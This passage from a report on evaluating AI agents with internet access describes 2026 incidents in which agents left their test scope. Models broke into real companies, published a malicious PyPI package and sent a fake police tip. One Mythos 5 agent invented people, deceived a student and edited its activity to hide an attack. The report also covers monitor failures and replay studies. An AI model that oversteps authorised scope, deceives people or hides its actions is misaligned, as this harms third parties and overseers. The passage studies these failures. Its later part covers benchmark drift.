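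Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that after the October disclosure, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. This is a weaker protection than approval, because an agent can send a form in a moment and a person has to be watching to stop it. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have been watching the random-page test closely enough to notice the tip when the agent sent it.

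Automatic monitors can check every run. Anthropic now uses measures that detect and block this kind of behaviour in most of its evaluations and most internal use of agents. When tested on the cases in Anthropic's report, the measures blocked every one. The test was necessary but easy to pass, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. It provides little evidence that the measures would block an unforeseen action. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that the measures are reliable.

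Any approval step also changes what the score means. If a reviewer rejects a bad submission and the agent then finds a better way to finish, the reviewer is partly responsible for the success. Evaluators can count rejected actions separately to measure how often the agent would have done harm, but they cannot see what would have happened next if those actions had gone through.

### Read-only tasks

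Giving agents only reading tasks removes most of these dangers, at least if the tools enforce the restriction. An agent that can fetch pages but not submit forms could not have sent the tip or the visa applications. Questions like those in BrowseComp suit this design because the agent only has to give an answer.

A rule against changing websites does not cover every harm. The agents that reached paid data without paying may have changed nothing on the websites, but they took something that the owner charges for. The link-shortening cases show another gap, because to shorten a link, an agent has to give the full address to an outside company, which stores it.

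The larger drawback of read-only tests is that they leave out work people want agents to do, such as booking appointments, returning parcels, renewing permits and answering email, all of which change someone else's records. An agent could do very well on a read-only test and still press "Continue" when it should have stopped.

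## Security tests that reached real people and organisations

A read-only connection would not work for most security tests, because the agent's task is to break into something. Evaluators usually have it attack a cyber range, which is a simulation of a real organisation's computer network. In the summer of 2026, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents working on such ranges had also attacked real targets.

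According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the main difference between the two cases is that AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, while Anthropic's agents got online through a mistake in a partner's set-up. Both cases involved capture-the-flag tasks and Claude Mythos 5, and in both the evaluators had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

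### The attack on an open-source project

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

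A Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) explains that the agent first failed with the intended methods, then noticed that a machine on the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's project there belonged to the system it was supposed to attack. It proposed a change that would add malicious code to the project, invented people to vouch for the change, and sent deceptive messages to real people. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

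The challenger was a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he didn't know he was arguing with AI, and that he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts contradicted him. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment, and the project's maintainer then refused the change. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment.

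AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful. A less suspicious student or a busier maintainer might have let the code through, which would have exposed anyone who installed the project.

### Break-ins from tests that were meant to be offline

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. The July report described three incidents, and a follow-up in September added a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

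| Model | Who was affected | What the agent did | Did it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Owners of 15 systems that installed a malicious package | Used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | No, it was preparing another package when its time ran out |
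| Internal research model | A company with no connection to the test | Broke into an application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Yes, once it realised that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties that Anthropic has not named | Broke into their systems | It had been unable to abort its task before the break-in |

The most damaging incident Anthropic had identified by July was Opus 4.7 reaching a database that held several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malware. The damage would probably have been greater if ordinary programmers had installed the package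 first.

The internal model's decision to stop is weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better to signs that a target is real. When Anthropic later replayed the run from intermediate points, the model continued the attack in most of the replays.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular accidentally gave internet access to some of OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and that the OpenAI models hacked a real target.

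### How the evaluators found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the most serious attack had lasted many hours, and the student had already posted a public warning. His warning could not alert AISI directly because nothing linked the invented accounts to a British government test.

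Anthropic took much longer to find its incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and found the first three the next day among 141,006 runs. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

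The fourth incident was therefore discovered because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review, and the much larger search only confirmed it. This is a reason to be cautious about quick searches elsewhere. METR (2026), for example, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

### Why the agents left the test

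AISI's first explanation is that the agent persisted on a very hard task. In some of its runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and the internal model could not reach its target at all. To study this, Anthropic built a task that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

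Broken tasks don't explain every incident. AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. In the PyPI case, according to a document in the range, a simulated employee would regularly install a certain package, and Anthropic thinks publishing a package under that name may have been the intended solution. Fixing faulty tasks should make incidents rarer, but an agent can still leave the range while following a plan that makes sense inside it.

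Another cause was that the agents had no clear rule about real targets. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with safety training. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stating the scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

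Its later experiments suggest that the timing of such a statement matters a great deal. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and it stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated only at the beginning could have had much less effect by the time the agent needed it.

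An early warning may still prevent the agent from choosing a harmful plan. Anthropic also replayed the AISI run, and Infobae summarises the results. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack began to warn that its actions could hurt real people, it attacked in 13% of replays instead of 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this effect momentum. The model seems to treat its own progress notes as proof that the plan is sound.

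If an agent rarely stops by itself once it has started, something else has to stop it. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its own incidents, and its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the internet was simulated. The alert at AISI came from network traffic, so mistaken reasoning by the agent could not affect it.

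Willison was most surprised that AISI had placed no limits on the network. Given that and the missing filters, he called the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Obsolete asks why AISI was running such a test without better controls only four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The question is fair, and AISI says it had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. Still, the conditions did not make an attack inevitable, since 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action.

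### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

In July, Anthropic said its models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told in their prompts that there was no internet. It called this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

Mythos 5 also treated real people as simulated in AISI's testing, which included internet access by design, so a false prompt cannot fully explain the mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

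The transcripts show why the first account seemed plausible. Before publishing the package, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026. Such a date may well be unexpected for a model trained on older text, but it is very poor evidence of a simulation.

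Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of them. It could recognise the evidence, but something about the preceding work led it to interpret the results differently.

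Another experiment tested whether the model's stated belief controlled its behaviour. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, researchers inserted evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet changed this. The model then never continued by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

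Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack, because the name matched and the company was reachable from the range. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Some models may therefore attack a target they know is real unless they also know that they lack permission.

AISI published its own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's analysis of the incident. The researchers placed Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original evaluation. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for treating the people it was attacking as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

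The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the run so far to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, and that this did not lower the attack rate. It also reports that whenever the model was wrong about whether a target was real, it had argued that a real target was not. Honest confusion would probably produce some errors in the other direction too, so the pattern supports AISI's view that the model was reasoning towards the conclusion that let it continue.

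Timing may explain why AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a warning cut attacks from 83% to 13%. Anthropic gave its warning before the attack began, while AISI's summary described what the agent had already done, so the agent may already have been more likely to continue. Differences in wording could also have mattered.

All experiments of this kind are hard to interpret because the replicas really are simulations. A model that says its targets are simulated is correct, and attacking them hurts nobody. Anthropic is therefore cautious about its newer models' results. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it is in one. That seems right for Mythos 5, whose similar reasoning had already led it to attack real people. It is less clear how far the percentages apply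 outside the replicas.

Mythos 5 seems to be unusually prone to this behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the AISI transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

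### The chance of at least one incident

A behaviour that is rare in any one run can become likely over a whole series. Let *p* be the probability that a run leads to an incident. The probability that it does not is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the probability that none of *N* runs leads to an incident is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

probability of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At AISI, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) included an unsanctioned action. At that rate, 50 runs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one such run. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, even 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of including one.

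Another evaluator can't use either figure to predict its own results. AISI's 8.2% is an average over seven very different models. At Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43, the probability of an incident in ten runs is about 90%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1 in 35, it is about 25%. The other five models had no incidents, so the formula gives zero, but with only 44 runs between them the true rate could still be 6% or 7%.

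The tasks also differed, and so did what each organisation counted. Anthropic's six runs all gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, whereas AISI counted any distinct action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts. AISI's count would be much lower by Anthropic's standard, and Anthropic's might be higher if it included every out-of-scope action.

The denominators are even less comparable. All of AISI's agents had open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained access, a looser condition. If only 1,000 of those runs were actually connected, the rate among them would be 6 in 1,000, and the probability of at least one incident in 500 connected runs would be about 95%. At the published rate, it would be only 2%.

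Dividing all seven affected runs by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search gives a rate of about one in 69 million. This is thousands of times lower than the rate from the first search because the larger collection includes many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The lower rate is not evidence that the agents were safer or that security tests with internet access are less dangerous.

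The formula also assumes that runs don't affect each other, but at AISI they did. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. If one of the ten runs with incidents had prompted the other nine, only one run in 122 would have started an incident independently, and the chance of at least one incident in 50 runs would fall from 99% to about 34%. But any incident would be more likely to spread to other runs.

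Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same task and attacked the same company, because the task's fictional target happened to share the company's name. If these four runs count as one incident, the probability of a new incident in 10,000 runs falls from 35% to about 19%.

The formula is more useful for showing how rare incidents would have to be. To keep the probability of any incident in 1,000 runs below 1%, an evaluator would need an incident rate of no more than about one in 100,000 runs. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 300,000 comparable runs without an incident, and each run could hurt somebody. Evaluators therefore can't show by testing that open access is safe enough for a new model, and have to limit what the agent can reach. AISI (2026) similarly concludes from its own case that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

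### Consent, notification and responsibility

A company that hires people to test its security agrees beforehand which systems they may attack. Nobody affected by these incidents had made any such agreement. In the AISI case, the model developers had accepted some risk by allowing the institute to switch off their filters, but the student and the maintainer had not accepted any and did not know that a test was taking place.

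The student's experience also shows the limits of AISI's statement that it found no real-world harm. He spent time investigating the code and arguing with invented people, and he came to doubt a correct judgement. This harm is small compared with a compromised software project, but evaluators running such an experiment on volunteers would normally have to ask their permission first.

AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the attack, according to *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service. Before publishing its findings a week later, AISI told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations notified the users the agent had dealt with and removed what it had left behind, which also prevented later agents from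 using it.

Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report on 30 July, but has since notified everyone affected. The longer delay for the victims came before Anthropic discovered the incidents. An organisation can't replace stolen passwords or warn its customers about a break-in it doesn't know about, and the people affected in January could not have heard from Anthropic before August.

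Anthropic initially withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations involved, and released only the one from the PyPI attack. Outsiders can check Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5 against that transcript, but they have to rely on the company's summaries for the other incidents. The victims have good reason to stay anonymous, since a published account of how an agent got in could help someone else do the same.

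It is less clear who would have to pay if an agent did serious damage. AISI ran its own test, but the developers supplied the models and let the institute disable the models' filters. In the other case, Irregular built the ranges and Anthropic wrote the false prompts. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairing its own procedures but does not settle how a court would divide the liability.

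A commentator quoted in Scientific American is wary of passing new laws after every incident. He thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may be enough to deal with the immediate failures in testing. He sees a larger question in who is responsible when businesses release agents for general use, and argues that people must answer for what agents do because people create them and give them their tasks. On this view, an evaluator could not avoid responsibility just because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

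Both organisations also asked METR for an independent review. In August, AISI was still working out the scope of its review. Anthropic signed an agreement for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. This wide access matters because, less than six weeks after giving its first account of its incidents, Anthropic found a fourth and changed its explanation of the other three.

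## How changing websites alter test results

An agent's score can be misleading if the websites it visits have changed since another agent took the same test, even if the agent copies no answers and harms nobody. These changes are hard to notice because a transcript may show that a shop no longer stocks an item, but not what another agent found there six months earlier.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured one effect of changing websites. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a studio to rent, and a judge model checks the agent's claims against the current versions of the pages it cites. The researchers graded the same finished runs three times, and the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The agents' answers had not changed, so either the web had changed or the judge was inconsistent. When the researchers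 graded another set of runs five times, the scores stayed within one point of each other, so inconsistent judging probably explains little of the fall.

Huang and colleagues also ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and graded each run's answers promptly. These scores showed no systematic decline, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. An agent that looks up a price today can report today's price. The fall from 69% to 61% therefore measures how quickly correct answers go out of date, not an increase in the tasks' difficulty. A benchmark that grades answers weeks after the run will penalise agents for changes they could not have foreseen.

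### What changes, and in which direction

| What changes | Usual effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Lowers it, if the answer key stays the same | A museum changes its opening hours, and the grader expects the old ones |
| The page or its layout | Either way, but usually lowers it for agents and graders built around the old page | A menu replaces a search box |
| The existence of a site or feature | Lowers it | A shop closes its online store |
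| Search rankings | Either way | The page with the main clue moves from third place to fortieth |
| The version that a visitor receives | Adds noise if it varies between runs, or shifts every score if it depends on location | A shop tests two checkout pages on random visitors |
| Bot checks | Lowers it | A site asks the agent to prove it is human |

Scores rise mainly when someone adds something useful to the web. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new analysis that summarises facts an agent previously had to collect from several places. Leaked answers and the pages that earlier agents' searches create also accumulate over time.

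An outdated answer key can also favour the wrong agent. If a company appoints a new chief executive, an agent that answers from memory may give the old name and pass, while an agent that looks up the current name fails. The average score may barely change, even though the test now penalises the skill it was meant to measure.

Redesigns do the most damage to agents built around the old pages. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with MindAct, a web agent trained in 2023 on saved pages, using 40 tasks. On saved pages, MindAct chose the right step 44% of the time and GPT-4 28%. On the live sites a year later, MindAct reached 26% of the required intermediate goals and GPT-4 reached 41%. The two measures differ, so MindAct's two scores can't be compared directly, but the change in ranking suggests that MindAct had learned the old pages too closely. The saved-page test may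 also explain part of the change, because it counts any route other than the recorded one as wrong.

The location an agent connects from can affect its score as much as the choice of model. Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent on 104 live tasks, and it completed 16.5% of them from a network address in the United States, 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. Three repetitions from the United States had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the lower British score is unlikely to be due to chance, but the higher Singapore score might be. An evaluator who moves a test to a server in another country could easily mistake the resulting difference in score for a change in the agent.

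Some bot checks depend on small details of the agent's browser. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains and tests web agents, reports that 43 tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary site had to be run separately because the browser identification used for the other tasks triggered the site's defences. Those tasks made up 7% of the test, so one browser setting could have lowered an agent's score by up to 7 percentage points.

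### How live benchmarks keep their tasks working

When a task in a live benchmark expires, the agent fails, often with no error to show why. *WebForge* (2026) calls this silent deprecation. Someone has to check for expired tasks, and Pan and colleagues partly automated this in Mind2Web-Live, a 2024 benchmark.

The researchers started from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks with saved pages, and selected 780 tasks that did not mention particular dates. About a year after Mind2Web's release, 96 of these tasks (12%) had expired completely. The researchers dropped another 142 because the instructions were ambiguous or they could not clearly define the steps to check. The remaining 542 tasks have 2,439 intermediate checks, each for a step that every successful route must include. For example, to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, an agent must reach the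 page of upcoming films, then filter by genre and sort the results, in either order. Where possible, the check uses the page's web address, which is less likely to change in a redesign than the position of a button.

Software periodically replays the recorded human clicks and reports any that no longer work. A person then repairs or deletes the task. Over three months, seven tasks expired and the recorded route changed for another 11, together about 3% of the benchmark. Each repair took about half as much human work as the original annotation.

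For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) later checked 650 tasks from the same original collection and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded routes. Tasks were not necessarily expiring faster than when Pan and colleagues found 12%, because the two studies counted different things. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks with dates and counted only those that had expired completely, whereas the 47% includes tasks with outdated routes, which may still be possible by another route.

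Xue and colleagues used some of the surviving tasks to build Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They left out sites with strong bot protection and promised to replace any task that stopped working with one of similar difficulty. The dataset's page, *Online-Mind2Web*, adds that the replacement should use the same website if possible. Since November 2025, a replacement's identifier has included a date to distinguish it from the old task.

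The page's log shows that the maintainers replaced or revised 49 tasks, 16% of the benchmark, between 5 April 2025 and 2 January 2026. They changed three of these tasks twice, and made 36 of the 52 changes on 3 November, after users reported problems. Some of those tasks had probably been broken for weeks or months, and any agent tested in the meantime would have lost points on them.

Other benchmarks try to make their tasks less sensitive to website changes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) sets broad questions that an agent can answer from many sites, and its judge can assess answers that change with time. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) takes a similar approach, but its graders still depend on 23 web addresses and, for 20 tasks, on answers taken from websites. The researchers promise to check all of these by hand periodically and to keep every earlier version of the benchmark. Readers can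 then see which tasks an old score refers to, but the saved versions don't preserve the websites, so it may be impossible to repeat the test.

### Why earlier WebVoyager scores were so high

Before Online-Mind2Web, developers often tested web agents on WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and some reported success rates close to 90%. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy. They wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one result and looked for the answer there, without clicking anything else. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web.

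The researchers then had people grade six well-known agents on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while the other four scored between 28% and 31%. WebVoyager's automatic judge had also inflated scores, because it often counted a task as a success based on the agent's false account of what it had done.

Most of the gap between 90% and these lower scores therefore came from easier tasks and lenient grading, and little of it came from drift. But tasks that an agent can solve through Google are also more exposed to drift, because the result depends on how Google ranks pages that day. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains Online-Mind2Web, requires every run to start from the specified website instead of a search engine. This makes scores easier to compare, though an agent might have found a better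 site by searching.

Website changes have since affected WebVoyager too. *RMSWeb* moved flight and hotel bookings to future dates and removed 55 of the 643 tasks because they could not be repaired. If those 55 are impossible, an agent that solves 70% of the remaining 588 tasks could score no more than 64% on the original set, so scores of 64% and 70% in different papers might come from the same agent.

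Recent Online-Mind2Web scores are hard to compare for similar reasons. In April 2026, Browser Use's cloud agent ranked first with 97.0% on Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published results. Steel.dev also lists 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and warns that OpenAI used a different judge, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Another entry, 90.53% for a system built on Claude Opus 4.6, does not equal a whole number of tasks out of 300, so the developers may have averaged several runs or left some tasks out.

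Princeton University's independent results, on a page called *Online Mind2Web*, are much lower. The best is 42.33%, for GPT-5 running in the agent software SeeAct. Princeton has paused adding new models, so its list leaves out the agents with reported scores above 90%. Much of the difference is probably real progress, but the agent software, the judge and some of the tasks changed too.

### What happens when 5% of the tasks break

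Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks and an agent succeeds on 60% of them. Over a year, 5% of the tasks, chosen at random, become impossible. The agent can now succeed only on the other 95%, so its expected score is

0.95 × 60% = 57%

The agent is as good as before, but its score has dropped by 3 points. If the 15 broken tasks are not a random selection, the drop could be anywhere from 0 points, for an agent that always failed them, to 5 points, for one that always solved them.

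A loss of 3 points is easy to miss in a single test because of sampling error. If every attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, the standard error of the score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 300) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points, so an evaluator couldn't confidently tell 57% from 60%. Running the whole test 25 times reduces each score's standard error to about 0.6 points, and that of the difference to about 0.8. The 3-point fall would then be clear, but the evaluator still couldn't tell from it whether the agent or the web had changed. Repetition can therefore make an evaluator more confident of a false conclusion, for example that an update has made the agent worse.

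The formula probably overstates how much a score varies when an agent repeats the same tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. Pan and colleagues ran six models three times each on their 104 live tasks, and the scores of five models varied less than the formula predicts. A few points of drift matter more when scores vary less by chance.

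### Why last year's score is a poor comparison

Now suppose that a newer agent, built too late to be tested last year, would have solved 62% of the original 300 tasks, 2 points more than the older one.

| | Last year, all tasks working | Now, 5% of tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 60.0% (published) | 57.0% |
| Newer agent | 62.0% (never measured) | 58.9% |

If the developers test only the newer agent and compare its 58.9% with the older agent's published 60%, the newer agent appears to be 1.1 points worse. If they also rerun the older agent now, the newer one leads by 1.9 points, which is close to the true difference.

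If a random share *d* of the tasks has become impossible since an older agent earned its published score *A*, a newer agent can match that score today only if it would have scored *A* / (1 − *d*) on the original tasks. With *d* at 5% and *A* at 60%, this is 63.2%. The maintainers of Online-Mind2Web changed 16% of its tasks. If all of those tasks had been impossible and had stayed in the benchmark, the newer agent would have needed 71.7%. A newer agent can also beat the published score without being any better if answers have leaked or helpful pages have appeared.

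Testing both agents at the same time removes the drift that affects them equally, and using the same tasks reduces the noise. If the two agents get the same result on 250 of the 300 tasks, only the other 50 can produce a difference between their scores. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.4 points, compared with 4 points for independent attempts. Alternating the agents task by task helps because a shop might run out of an item between one agent's test in the morning and the other's in the afternoon.

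*RMSWeb* tested all its models within the same period because scores can drift as sites change. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that such comparisons are repeatable. When they repeated their test, the ranking stayed the same, and 299 of 342 pairwise comparisons between agents on individual tasks (87%) came out the same way. Some of the other 43 may have changed by chance, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

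Simultaneous testing does not help with changes that affect only one of the agents. For example, a bot check may block one agent's browser and let the other through. The agents can also interfere with each other. If they share a network address, one may use up a website's daily request limit before the other arrives.

### Expiry dates, replacements and reference agents

Evaluators cannot always rerun the older agent, because its developer may have withdrawn the model or the test may cost too much. In those cases, they have to limit drift in the benchmark or estimate how large it is.

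Evaluators can give a task an expiry date, after which they stop using it. The date is easy to set for a task such as booking a hotel for 14 March, but evaluators don't know when a shop will redesign its website. The benchmark also shrinks as tasks expire. Moving the booking to a later date keeps the task usable but may change its difficulty, since hotels are fuller in some weeks than in others.

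Replacing expired tasks keeps the benchmark the same size, but the new tasks may be easier or harder. Suppose 36 of 300 tasks expire, and an agent that would have solved 40% of them solves 60% of their replacements. Its score on the full benchmark rises by 2.4 points, nearly as much as the drift in the earlier example. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers try to choose replacements that take a person as many steps as the old tasks, but two ten-step tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

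Publishing the result of every task lets readers correct for replaced tasks without rerunning the agents. They can remove those tasks from last year's results and compare the two agents on the rest. OSU NLP releases these per-task results for the agents it has evaluated. This does not correct for tasks that changed without anybody noticing.

A reference agent is an unchanged agent that evaluators rerun with every new test. If it scored 60% last year and scores 57% now, they can attribute the loss to website drift and adjust a newer agent's score to match. The reference agent kept 95% of its earlier score, so a newer agent's 58.9% would be divided by 0.95, giving 62%. A model with downloadable weights works well as the reference because its developer cannot alter or withdraw it.

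The estimate has sampling error of its own, so evaluators have to run the reference agent many times to detect a loss of 3 points. Princeton lists costs from $5 to about $1,610 for one pass through Online-Mind2Web, although a counting error has doubled some of its figures. Evaluators could afford to run the $5 agent, SeeAct with Gemini 2.0 Flash, every week, but it solved only 27% of the tasks. If a task that only the best agents can solve became impossible, its score would not change.

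### Stored pages

Evaluators can also save each page as the agent sees it, so that a grader can check an answer against the page the agent read, even if the price has changed since. This would have prevented most of the fall that Huang and colleagues measured, although they deliberately used live pages because an outdated answer is less useful to a person who acts on it. Saved pages take up storage space and may contain personal information, and they only help with grading, because the next agent tested will still see different pages.

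Saved pages are hard to use in place of a live site because they record only what one visitor saw, so a button that the visitor did not press may lead nowhere. Xue and colleagues point out that an agent tested on such pages can only follow the recorded route. Some evaluators therefore build whole websites. For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) made 65 artificial sites on which every run can start from the same state. Six people working eight hours a week took about a month to build the sites and another three months to create 369 tasks.

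Research questions do not usually require an agent to press buttons, so a frozen corpus of documents may be enough. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for BrowseComp. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. People then marked the supporting passages and searched for more pages where the evidence was incomplete. To make the search difficult, the researchers added pages that Google returned for parts of the question but that did not support the answer.

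The corpus has 100,195 documents, and it took 14 students more than 400 hours to label the evidence. The researchers dropped about a third of the original 1,266 questions because o3 failed to provide evidence for 124, they could not download all the pages for another 137, and 175 failed the human check. The remaining 830 may be easier than the original set, since somebody could still find the evidence for them.

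A frozen corpus lets researchers measure how much the search engine contributes to a score. Chen and colleagues gave each model two search tools over the same documents: BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses a neural network to compare meanings.

| Model | Accuracy with word matching | Accuracy with the neural search tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
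| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Changing the search tool more than doubled the scores of three models. It also reversed the ranking of the two Claude models, though the gaps between them are small enough to be chance. Search companies probably make much smaller changes from month to month, but they do not have to announce them. An evaluator who uses live search could therefore mistake an improvement in the search engine for an improvement in the agent.

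Scores on a frozen corpus do not measure how well an agent would do on the live web. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search, between its two results on the stored documents. The search tool's design also affects the score. The agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, roughly a page of text, and for about one question in seven, the answer did not appear in that part of any document containing it. All the agents faced the same limit, so comparisons between them are still fair.

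*CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus and also has them search for answers to the same 830 questions in a larger collection of 553 million web documents that nobody had selected for the benchmark. This is closer to the scale of a real search.

### How RetroSearch imitates a live search

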